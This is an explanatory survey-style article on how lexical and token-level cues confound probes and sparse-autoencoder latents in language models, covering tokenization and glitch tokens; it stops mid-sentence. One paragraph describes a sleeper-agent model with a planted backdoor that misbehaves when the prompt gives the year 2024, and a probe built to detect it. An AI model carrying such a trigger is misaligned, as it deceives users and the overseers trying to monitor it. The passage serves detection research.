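# How token identity and word choice confound probes and sparse-autoencoder latents in language models

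## Probes, sparse autoencoders and the problem of surface cues

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, which interpretability researchers study to find out what information about the text they carry. Two standard tools for this are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on these numbers, without changing the model, to predict a labelled property, such as whether the text is about finance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that reconstructs the same numbers from a few active units in a large dictionary. Researchers train it without labels, then look at what each unit responds to.

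Probes and sparse autoencoders can both appear to detect a concept when they are only responding to words associated with it. Texts about finance contain words like "loan" and "bank", so a detector that responds to those words will look like a finance detector until somebody tests it on finance texts that lack them or on other texts that contain them. A lexical confound is a correlation of this kind between a concept and particular tokens, phrases or vocabulary, which lets a detector succeed without detecting the concept itself.

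*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that someone can identify again across different contexts. The survey uses the word "bank" to show why this takes care. The word can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, depending on the surrounding sentence, and a real finance detector should activate on "bank" only in the financial sense.

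### From text to activations

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are units from the model's fixed vocabulary. Each token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and the model receives it as a number. Token identity means which vocabulary entry is at a position, regardless of context. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector from a lookup table, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about money.

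The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the whole arrangement as a residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. At one position, after layer $\ell$, the sum is

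$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$ add. The vector $h_\ell$ is the activation at that position and layer.

The embedding remains a term in this sum at every depth. Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, though they saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do delete information. The current token's identity is therefore present from the start, and removing it takes extra computation.

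In a standard language model, attention also runs in only one direction, so the activation at position $t$ depends only on tokens $1$ to $t$, in the notation of *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). In "She sat on the bank of the river", for example, the activation at "bank" can't reflect "river", which comes later. A fair test sentence therefore has to put the words that settle the meaning before the ambiguous word.

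### How a probe works

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

A linear probe multiplies the activation by a vector of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result into a probability $p$. Researchers run labelled texts through the frozen model, save the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ fits the labels. They then measure the probe's accuracy on held-out texts. A probe for many classes works the same way, with one row of weights per class. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to sort words into 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model, and it was 97.2% accurate. To help distinguish knowledge of grammar from a memorised list of words, they used control tasks, which give every word type (each distinct word form) a random but fixed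 label.

Because the probe is linear, its score splits up just as the residual stream does:

$$w \cdot h_\ell = w \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} w \cdot (a_k + m_k)$$

The first term depends only on the current token (some models also mix in the position), so it is the same for "bank" in the river sentence and the money sentence. If the probe is trained to distinguish finance articles from gardening articles, a high first term for "bank", "loan" and "mortgage" may be enough, and training then doesn't push $w$ any further. Any difference between the two senses of "bank" must come from the later terms, and ultimately from attention, because only attention brings in information from other positions.

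Other probes cover a whole text at once. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) is a recent example: it averages the activations of Llama-3.1-8B over all positions in the prompt and fits a logistic probe for each concept at every layer. Averaging has an awkward side effect. If $e(v)$ is the embedding of vocabulary entry $v$, and $v$ occurs $n_v$ times in a text of $T$ tokens, the average of the embeddings is

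$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(x_t) = \sum_{v} \frac{n_v}{T}\, e(v)$$

A linear probe on this average is only a weighted word count. At higher layers, the average also carries contextual information, but the word count is still one term in the probe's score. As precautions, the study uses held-out prompts and negative examples that are close in meaning but omit the concept. But a prompt that omits a concept will often omit its usual words too, in which case the word count still separates the two groups.

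### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a long vector $z$, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is one latent, which "fires" when it is above zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the latents that fired, each scaled by how strongly it fired. There are usually many more latents than activation dimensions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion 512-dimensional MLP activations from a one-layer model.

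Training minimises a loss with two parts, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call the reconstruction loss and the sparsity loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed activation. The second sums the latents' values, which penalizes keeping many latents active; a larger $\lambda$ means fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers also fix the length of the decoder's columns. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every value in $z$ and lengthen the columns to compensate, lowering the penalty without making $z$ sparser. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents.

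This loss has no term for concepts. Training keeps a latent if it helps lower the loss, and an obvious way to do that is to use latents for frequent tokens, a tendency that *Tokenized SAEs* sets out to correct. A person or a language model labels the latents afterward by looking at the texts where each one fires. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the first five latents of one early-layer dictionary. Its descriptions were parts of people's names, actions by a subject or object, the letter "W" and words beginning with it, the number 5, and legal terms. A couple of these are about written characters and one is about a subject area, but the SAE's output doesn't indicate which latents are which.

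### Four cues behind one detection

When a finance detector fires at "bank", it may be responding only to the current token. Detectors like this are common. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined the lower half of several models and found that in the largest ones, a substantial proportion of neurons are highly specialised, each activated by just one to five tokens in the vocabulary. Bricken and colleagues found latents for single tokens such as "span" and "file" in a copy of their model with randomly shuffled weights, which shows that a single-token latent can arise without anything the model learned.

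A slightly wider cue is the short phrase that ends at the current token, such as "savings bank". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) studies neurons in the Pythia models that respond to compound words, and Bricken and colleagues describe a latent that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Cunningham and colleagues found separate latents for the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". These neurons and latents are sensitive to context, but only to a single word of it.

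The cue can also be the vocabulary of the whole text so far, such as "deposit" two sentences back or "interest rate" in the title. Bricken and colleagues found many latents that fire throughout one kind of text, such as DNA sequences. They found even more token-in-context latents, which fire on one token but only in certain contexts. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose.

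The last cue is context-dependent meaning, which is what people usually have in mind when they call something a finance detector. The table shows how an idealised detector for each cue responds at the final word of four sentences.

| Sentence | Sense | Token "bank" | Phrase "savings bank" | Money words in the text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She paid the cheque in at her savings bank | money | fires | fires | fires | fires |
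| He tied the boat up at the river bank | river | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| Tired of loans and interest rates, the accountant fished from the bank | river | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| Muddy from the river and smelling of trout, he queued in the bank | money | fires | silent | silent | fires |

The last three detectors give the same results on the first two sentences. Most text resembles those sentences, so a high score on ordinary held-out text is weak evidence of which cue a detector uses.

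Researchers can deliberately construct cases for the other two rows. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did so for probes that predict what kind of capability a user's query calls for, using 220 queries whose surface wording points the wrong way. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got 79% of these right on the dimension under test, against about 62% for classifiers that had only the text. The probes beat a plain word-count baseline by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the dimension. This is good evidence that probes can pick up more than vocabulary, but it covers only one set of probes, and "surface wording" here means whatever those particular text classifiers could use.

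In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs by holding the token constant instead. They collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same sense and half with different senses ("space" between the stars, "space" between his teeth), and checked whether the strongest latent at that word was the same in both. An SAE whose strongest latent for "space" was the same regardless of sense, and likewise for every other word, would get every same-sense pair right and every different-sense pair wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. In GPT-2 small, SAEs on deeper layers separated the senses better, and so did SAEs on attention outputs, which fits with attention being how context reaches a token. SAE designs that improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction had lower overall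 scores than the plain ReLU version, so reconstructing the activation better doesn't necessarily produce latents that track sense. The test doesn't fully exclude vocabulary as a cue, since the surrounding words can also differ between senses; the sentence about outer space, for example, also mentions astronauts.

### When a word is a confound

Responding to a particular word is a fault in a detector only if someone claims that it detects something else. For example, a latent that fires on "dog" is a good "dog" latent, but it would be a mistake to report it as a latent for pets or loyalty.

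Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe latent can legitimately depend on token identity. They say it detects apostrophes, and when they removed it from the activation, the model's score for "s" as the next token fell more than its score for any other token. The same is true of Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. A script is a set of characters, so token identity is almost enough to determine whether it is present. Part-of-speech tagging is less clear-cut. The word "the" is legitimate evidence of an article, but a probe that had memorised "bank" as a noun would mislabel it in "you can bank on it".

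The surface cue is often a word that tends to appear alongside a concept without expressing it. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict relations and scored how much each token contributed. "Crosses" scored high, as it should, but so did "bridge", which tends to appear with that relation but doesn't express it. Only 5.3% to 7.7% of the probes' wrong answers aligned strongly with the typical vocabulary of the predicted relation, and the paper concludes that lexical cues contribute to the probes' predictions but don't primarily drive them. This seems right for the errors, but a lexical shortcut usually produces correct answers, because the words and the relation usually occur together, and a count of errors misses those cases.

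### What an activation contains and what a detector uses

Whether the activation at "bank" contains the concept of finance is a different question from whether a particular detector uses that concept, though the two are easily confused.

The first question, whether activations contain a concept, is nearly trivial if taken literally. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different inputs to a transformer language model give different activations. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the activations. The activations therefore contain anything that could be worked out from the text. Hewitt and Liang had already pointed out that a flexible enough probe can learn any task from a lossless encoding, given enough training data. The question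 is only useful with a stricter definition of "contain", usually that a simple read-out, typically linear, can recover the concept beyond what the words alone would give.

Even on the strict reading, what an activation contains and what a detector uses are separate questions. Suppose the probe from the finance and gardening articles fires at every "bank", including riverbanks. That behavior reflects the probe's weights. The activation may still separate the two senses cleanly, and a second probe, trained only on sentences containing "bank", might find the direction that separates them. The second probe's success wouldn't show that the first one distinguishes the senses. Researchers therefore study an activation's contents by training new probes with the words held constant, and study what an existing detector uses by changing its input text while leaving the detector unchanged.

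Testing whether the model uses the information requires separate evidence. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can accurately detect information that no later layer depends on. One check they describe, amnesic probing, removes the probe's direction from the activation and measures whether the model's behaviour changes.

A detector can be useful for monitoring before anyone has answered that last question. The survey gives an example from 2024, when MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for a model with a planted backdoor. The model behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and badly when it gave 2024. They took the difference between activations on pairs of prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" and with "no". That direction identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, where 100% is perfect ranking and 50% is chance.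 The prompts in each pair differ by a single word, so the contrast appears lexical, yet the detector worked on prompts that weren't distinguished by that word. However, this model's bad behaviour always occurs with a particular string in the prompt, so the AUROC alone doesn't show whether the detector responds to the model being about to misbehave or to something that the string "2024" leaves in the activations.

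## How much of an activation the current token and its neighbours determine

A detector can respond to the word "bank" instead of the concept of finance only if the activation still contains information about that word. The embedding does, because it depends on little else. This is less clear thirty layers later. Published measurements range from near-perfect recovery of the word to recovery well under half the time, depending on the model, the layer and what the researchers measured.

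### How the token and its neighbours get in

In "She paid the cheque in at the bank", the activation at "bank" starts as the embedding of "bank". The first layer's attention then adds a weighted mix of the vectors at every word up to and including "bank". By the second layer, the vector at "cheque" also contains something from "She" and "paid", so after a few layers the activation at "bank" can depend on each earlier word both directly and through the words in between.

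Later layers can delete the embedding, or they can weaken its influence by adding much larger vectors, which make it a small part of the total. In the second case, a probe can still read the embedding.

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) decomposes an activation into a sum of one vector per input token and a term for the network's biases. The decomposition takes the attention weights as given and replaces each MLP with a local linear approximation. The vector from "bank" still varies from text to text, since the attention weights depend on the other words.

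### The share of variance that the token explains

Suppose researchers collect many activations from one layer. Let $x$ be the token at the position of activation $h$, $\mu_x$ the average activation over all occurrences of that token, and $\mu$ the average over everything. The share of variance explained by token identity is

$$\text{share} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mu_x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2}$$

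The numerator is the mean within-token variance, which measures how far activations lie from the average for their own token. The denominator is the total variance.

In an example with one coordinate and four activations, token A gives the values 1 and 3, and token B gives 7 and 9. The overall mean is 5, so the squared distances from it are 16, 4, 4 and 16, and the total variance is 10. The token means are 2 and 8. Every value is 1 away from its token's mean, so the within-token variance is 1. Token identity therefore accounts for 1 − 1/10, or 90%, of the variance.

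The share doesn't cleanly separate the token's contribution from the context's. "Francisco" nearly always follows "San", so the average activation at "Francisco" includes whatever attention usually brings in from "San", and the formula counts all of that as the contribution of "Francisco".

The share can also understate the token's role. For example, a coordinate might be +1 for token A and −1 for token B in financial texts, with the signs reversed everywhere else. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the coordinate averages zero for both tokens and the share is 0%, even though predicting the coordinate requires knowing the token.

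### What distorts the measure

Rare tokens inflate the share of variance attributed to token identity. If a token occurs only once, its activation equals the token's average, so its within-token variance is zero. A sample in which every token occurred once would therefore give a share of 100%. The bias shrinks as tokens occur more often. If activations were pure noise, the expected share across many tokens would be about 50% with two occurrences of each and about 2% with 50.

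One remedy is to require a minimum number of occurrences, and another is the split-half method that Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use for a related decomposition in *Everyone Was Right*. They divide the occurrences into two halves, estimate each component in each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates. Noise that differs between the halves averages out of this product, while a real effect remains because it appears in both.

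A few very large coordinates can also dominate the measure, because variance squares each deviation from the mean. If the token fully explains 1,000 coordinates with variance 1 each and has no effect on one coordinate with variance 9,000, its share of the total variance is 10%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found such outliers in a real model, with values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such outliers, one or two directions can account for more than half of a middle layer's variance. Researchers can first rescale every coordinate to the same variance, but then coordinates that carry nothing of interest count as much as the rest.

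Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, can make any two activations in a layer look alike because they often share a large mean vector. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

Subtracting the mean introduces its own problem, which *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) describes. If $K$ centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, however they are arranged. For 100 token averages, that is about −0.01. Researchers therefore can't tell from an average near zero whether the model has spread its tokens apart, and have to look at the individual pairs.

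### Recent variance measurements

Abrahao measured what share of the variance in activations occurs among instances of the same token, using 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The analysis included only tokens with at least 50 occurrences. Near the output, this within-token share was 69% in GPT-2 XL and 79% to 91% in the other 13 models. It changed little between models of 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, or when the analysis was expanded from about 500 tokens to more than 24,000.

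Abrahao grouped a late layer's activations by the next token, so in "at the bank" the activation at "the" goes into the group for "bank". The next token explained 9% to 21% of an activation. This result doesn't limit how much the activations depend on the current token.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports three experiments in which each sequence has a hidden task, and measures how much activation variance remains once both the task and the current token are known. Very little remains at late positions. This is consistent with an activation being largely the current token plus something that stays constant across the sequence, although the joint figure doesn't show how much each contributes.

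Houghton and colleagues group by the word itself. For a word $i$ in grammatical class $c$, such as "walk" as a verb, they average the activations and split the result:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Here $\alpha$ is what the noun and verb uses of "walk" have in common, $\beta$ is what verbs have in common, and $\gamma$ is what is specific to "walk" as a verb. Across six pretrained transformers, $\gamma$ was consistently present and grew with depth. So a word's contribution to an activation depends on how the text uses it, much as in the example with reversed signs. The method averages over contexts, so it leaves out the variation among sentences that use "walk" as a verb.

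The $\gamma$ part can arise even when the language is regular. The researchers also trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class had strictly additive effects. Networks with ReLU units still developed a small $\gamma$, which purely linear networks can't do. It was detectable in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

### Replacing the text with its last few tokens

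A more direct test is to delete the earlier context and see how much the activation changes. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) used cosine similarity to compare GPT-2 small's activations on a full text with its activations on only the last $n$ tokens. They judged that using the last three tokens generally approximated the full-text activations adequately throughout the network.

Whether a cosine similarity of 0.9 is adequate depends on the use. At that value, the best rescaled copy of the short-context activation misses 19% of the full activation's squared length (1 − 0.9² = 0.19), which could be enough to encode the topic of the text or the sense of an ambiguous word. Plain cosine similarity also includes the mean common to all activations, so a high value can overstate how much of the variation around that mean the last three tokens reproduce.

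A second comparison, by Dooms and Wilhelm, deals with this better. They compared the final activations of 38,000 prompts in several models with the activations that each token produces on its own after a start-of-text marker. They recorded the similarity to the closest token in the vocabulary, to the prompt's own final token, and to its first token as a control. Similarity to the closest token was very high in every model and layer, and the final token was often nearly as close. The first token shares the layer's common mean, so its similarity is a rough estimate of how similar any token would be because of that mean alone.

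Dooms and Wilhelm also counted how often the final token was the closest of all tokens to the activation, treating tokens that differ only in case or spacing as the same. It was closest more than 20% of the time in every model and layer, even in Gemma 2B with its vocabulary of 256,000. A match by chance would be extremely rare, and a mean shared by all candidates can't by itself pick out the right one. But at a rate of 20%, context would still have moved the activation closer to some other token four times in five. The results support a strong local influence, which Dooms and Wilhelm think helps explain why many SAE latents respond to short phrases, but they don't justify treating an activation as interchangeable with its last token.

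The influence of more distant tokens seems to grow with depth. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of Llama 3.2-1B's activations (roughly, how much information they hold) at token positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. Entropy rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off. In deeper layers, it levels off at a higher value and after more tokens. The estimates come from an autoencoder trained separately for each layer and position, so the pattern is more informative than the exact values.

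### Decoding the word at each layer

Li and Subramani trained probes on the activations of 25 language models to predict a word's lexeme, or base form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They mostly used English but also included five other languages. At each layer they fitted a linear probe and a nonlinear one, an MLP with 64 hidden units.

Inflection remained easy to decode. Linear probes on English were about 90% to 98% accurate at all the depths reported, in every model. Lexeme accuracy usually fell with depth, as these percentages for three of the models show:

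| Model and probe | Start | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, linear | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B, MLP | 97.6 | 89.1 | 82.3 | 68.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, linear | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, MLP | 86.3 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 84.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, linear | 84.5 | 79.9 | 61.0 | 65.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MLP | 79.2 | 95.9 | 90.1 | 88.6 | 73.1 |

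Li and Subramani conclude that lexical identity becomes increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers. Qwen2.5-1.5B fits that well. Halfway through the model, the linear probe identifies the lexeme 61% of the time and the MLP 90%. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the linear probe does better than the MLP at every depth in the table. The MLP has to compress each activation into 64 units before choosing among a large number of lexemes, while the linear probe has no such bottleneck. Higher accuracy from the MLP is therefore evidence of nonlinear encoding, but lower accuracy may be due to the probe itself.

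As the researchers acknowledge, the difference between lexeme and inflection may also arise because the lexeme task is harder at every layer, since there are far more lexemes than inflections and many are rare. Their control labels for the inflection task avoid this problem. They also gave each word form a random label, which a probe can predict only by recognising the word. Control accuracy, calculated by subtracting the reported selectivity from the reported accuracy, falls for linear probes on Pythia-6.9B from about 92% at the start of the model to 56% halfway through and 47% at the end. Because the task is the same at every depth and only the activations change, this fall shows that word identity becomes harder to read linearly.

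Training appears to produce this decline. In checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, lexeme accuracy was highest early in training and tended to fall as training continued, while inflection accuracy stayed high. The location of the remaining word information also fits the residual-stream picture. In middle layers, lexeme accuracy was roughly 60% to 90% from the residual stream and only 20% to 40% from attention outputs, which mostly bring in information from other positions. That comparison probably understates what attention outputs contain, because the researchers averaged over all the heads in a layer.

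A probe can decode a variable accurately even when that variable explains little of the activation's variance. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) shows this in a five-layer transformer trained on an artificial language with known hidden variables. In the third layer, a linear probe could read one of these variables almost perfectly, although the variable explained no more than about 10% of the variance. The variable occupied its own directions, so the rest of the variance didn't interfere. This matters for lexical confounds because a probe can exploit a word that contributes very little to the activation overall.

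### Where the tokens of a word disappear

Token identity fades early and sharply in one common situation, when the tokenizer splits a word into several pieces. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything useful by itself. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token, the three before it and the one after. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each of these five positions, on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text.

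They then tested the probes at the last token of names such as "Star Wars". In the early layers, accuracy for both the current token and the preceding ones dropped steeply at "Wars", but not at "Star" or other tokens in the same prompts. Tests on more than 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia showed the same pattern. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name.

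"Erasure" means that a linear probe no longer finds the token. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that activations determine the input exactly, which implies that the information is still there in some form. The probes were trained on all kinds of positions, so the model could also be storing tokens differently at the ends of words. However, the researchers found no sign that an imbalance in the training data caused the drop.

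Erasure also doesn't reliably show where words end. When Feucht and colleagues used it to extract a vocabulary from Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences recovered from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or named entities, and the method missed most of the words and names in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the recovered sequences were such words or names. Its token vocabulary is four times larger, so fewer words are split into several tokens, and many of the sequences were longer expressions or pieces of code.

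The artificial language shows more clearly why a model might do this. Its sentences come from a tree in which each hidden symbol expands into a pair of symbols, until the last level produces the visible tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that after the first layer, the activation at the first token of a pair encodes that token, while the activation at the second encodes the hidden symbol behind the pair. That symbol captures everything about the two tokens that helps predict later ones. This result comes from one grammar and one training run, but it closely resembles what happens at "Wars".

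Lexical confounds remain after erasure, but a detector is then likely to respond to the word or name instead of the token. A detector that reads the activation at "astern", the last piece of "northeastern", may no longer have easy access to the token "astern", but it can respond to the whole word, which is still a surface cue. Li and Subramani read split words at their last piece because earlier research had located word-level meaning there.

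Deeper layers also carry more non-local information. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how strongly activations at different distances in the same text resemble each other, after removing the common mean. In five pretrained models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3-8B, the total resemblance grew roughly steadily with depth. Part of this growth comes from a component shared by the whole text, which remains when the positions are shuffled. For a finance detector, this component could reflect the article's topic or only the words used so far. The measurement can't distinguish the two because it doesn't identify what the component represents.

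## Tokenizer irregularities and under-trained tokens

The word "bank" has several tokens in a typical vocabulary. A rarer word may have no token of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces. Some tokens hardly ever occur in the model's training text. These irregularities come from how developers build vocabularies, and they give probes and latents more surface cues to respond to.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

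Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts with a vocabulary of single characters or bytes, then repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a corpus as a new token until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

Suppose the corpus consists of "bank" six times, "tank" three times and "ant" twice. The most frequent pair is "a" and "n", with 11 occurrences, so "an" becomes a token. Then "an" and "k" merge into "ank" (nine occurrences), "b" and "ank" into "bank" (six), and "t" and "ank" into "tank" (three). To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. It makes "bank" one token and splits "banks" into "bank" and "s". "Bank" becomes "B" and "ank", because no merge involves the capital letter, and the typo "bnak" stays as four single letters.

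Language model vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, so common variants of a word get their own tokens. Many tokenizers also attach a space to the word after it, so "bank" in the middle of a sentence has a different token from "bank" at the start of a text or after an opening bracket. The capitalized "Bank" and the plural "banks" may also have their own tokens, each with and without the space. The token IDs don't show that these are forms of one word, so any similarity between their embeddings comes from training.

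### Token count as a cue for probes

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish financial products from vegetables, and puts each word at the end of the same sentence. A tokenizer might split three of the sentences like this, with "␣" marking a space that belongs to the token:

| Sentence | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They sell loans | They | ␣sell | ␣loans | |
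| They sell mortgages | They | ␣sell | ␣mortg | ages |
| They sell cabbages | They | ␣sell | ␣cabb | ages |

When a word is split into pieces, the researcher has to choose which piece to read. The activation at "␣cabb" can't reflect the "ages" that comes after it, so the word could still be "cabbies". At the last piece, "mortgages" and "cabbages" have the same token, so the probe can separate them only by what attention has brought in from position 3. The last piece is usually the better choice because models seem to form a representation of the whole word there while information about the piece itself weakens.

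But reading the last piece also gives the probe two cues that are unrelated to meaning and show whether the word is a single token. The first is position. "Loans" ends at position 3 and "cabbages" at position 4, and GPT-2, for example, adds a position vector to every embedding. The second is a leading space, which the last token has if the word is whole but not if the tokenizer has split it.

If 90% of the financial words are single tokens but only 30% of the vegetables are, a rule that labels every single-token word "financial" and every other word "vegetable" gets 90% of the financial words and 70% of the vegetables right. With classes of equal size, that is 80% accuracy. A probe that scores 85% is then 35 points above chance but only five points better than counting tokens. Researchers can avoid this confound by choosing words so that both classes have the same mix of token counts, or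 they can at least report how well the count alone predicts the label.

Probes that classify whole texts have a similar problem. Tokenizers tend to split misspellings, unusual names and computer code into more pieces than ordinary prose. A probe for careless writing, for example, could score well just by detecting fragments of words.

### Separate latents for variants of a word

An SAE also receives a different activation for each variant. Suppose the activations at "␣bank" and "Bank" are $v + d$ and $v - d$, where $v$ is their shared component. A single latent with direction $v$ leaves a squared error of $\lVert d \rVert^2$ at every occurrence. Two latents, one per variant, remove that error, and only one of them is active at a time, so the sparsity penalty hardly rises if $d$ is small. With a large dictionary, the loss therefore favors separate latents for variants of a frequent word. This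 is a prediction, and how often it happens will depend on the SAE and the layer.

Separate latents for variants of the same word can mislead someone testing what a latent detects. If a latent fires on "␣bank" in an article but not on "Bank" in the headline, it can look sensitive to context when it is only sensitive to the leading space or capital letter. Someone studying only that latent might also conclude that the SAE misses finance in headlines, although another latent covers them. A fair test tries all the common variants and matches spacing and capitalization between texts that should activate the latent and texts that shouldn't.

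### Where under-trained tokens come from

Developers normally fix a model's vocabulary before training, and they often build it from a smaller or different collection of text than the one they train the model on. As a result, some tokens occur rarely or never in the training data. Many people call these under-trained tokens "glitch tokens" because of their effects on the model's output.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a user asked OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. The tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model gave a reasonable answer. When the user deleted the space in "The Nitrome", the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes.

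"TheNitrome" is a leftover from merging. BPE keeps every intermediate token, even if a longer token later replaces it almost everywhere. In the toy corpus, "ank" stays in the vocabulary although every "ank" has been merged into "bank" or "tank". *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces "TheNitrome" to the longer token "TheNitromeFan", a username. Land and Bartolo also found that a single document can add tokens to a vocabulary. Several under-trained tokens in the code model StarCoder2 come from one file that repeats a long string of pseudo-Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

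The mismatch between the two sets of training data seems to matter a great deal. Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each model and counted how many were severely under-trained. Some of the models share a tokenizer but not their training data:

| Model | Tokenizer | Model's training data | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | closer to the tokenizer's | 67 of 999 |
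| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | further from the tokenizer's | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | further from the tokenizer's | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | same as the tokenizer's | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | different from the tokenizer's | 178 of 993 |

The models also differ in size and training, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But the counts change in the expected direction for both tokenizers.

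### Finding under-trained tokens from the embeddings

Land and Bartolo look for signs of under-training in the embeddings. A language model has input embeddings and output embeddings, and it compares the output embeddings with its final activation to score every possible next token. The right sign to look for depends on whether the model has a separate table for each or uses one table for both, which is called tied embeddings.

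If a model has separate input and output embedding tables, an input embedding gets no training signal unless its token appears in the training text. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so an unused embedding drifts toward zero. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies its length by 0.99997, which leaves about 5% after 100,000 steps. A short input embedding in these models is therefore a sign that the token may be under-trained.

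Tied embeddings don't shrink in this way, because training changes every output embedding at every step. If $h$ is the final activation, $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the output embedding $E_i$ by

$$\Delta E_i = -\eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h$$

For a token that is never correct, $y_i$ is always 0, and every step pushes $E_i$ away from the current $h$. All such tokens get pushed away from much the same activations, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take a set $R$ of tokens that are certainly unused, such as placeholders that the developers reserved for later, and average their embeddings. They then measure each token's cosine distance from that average:

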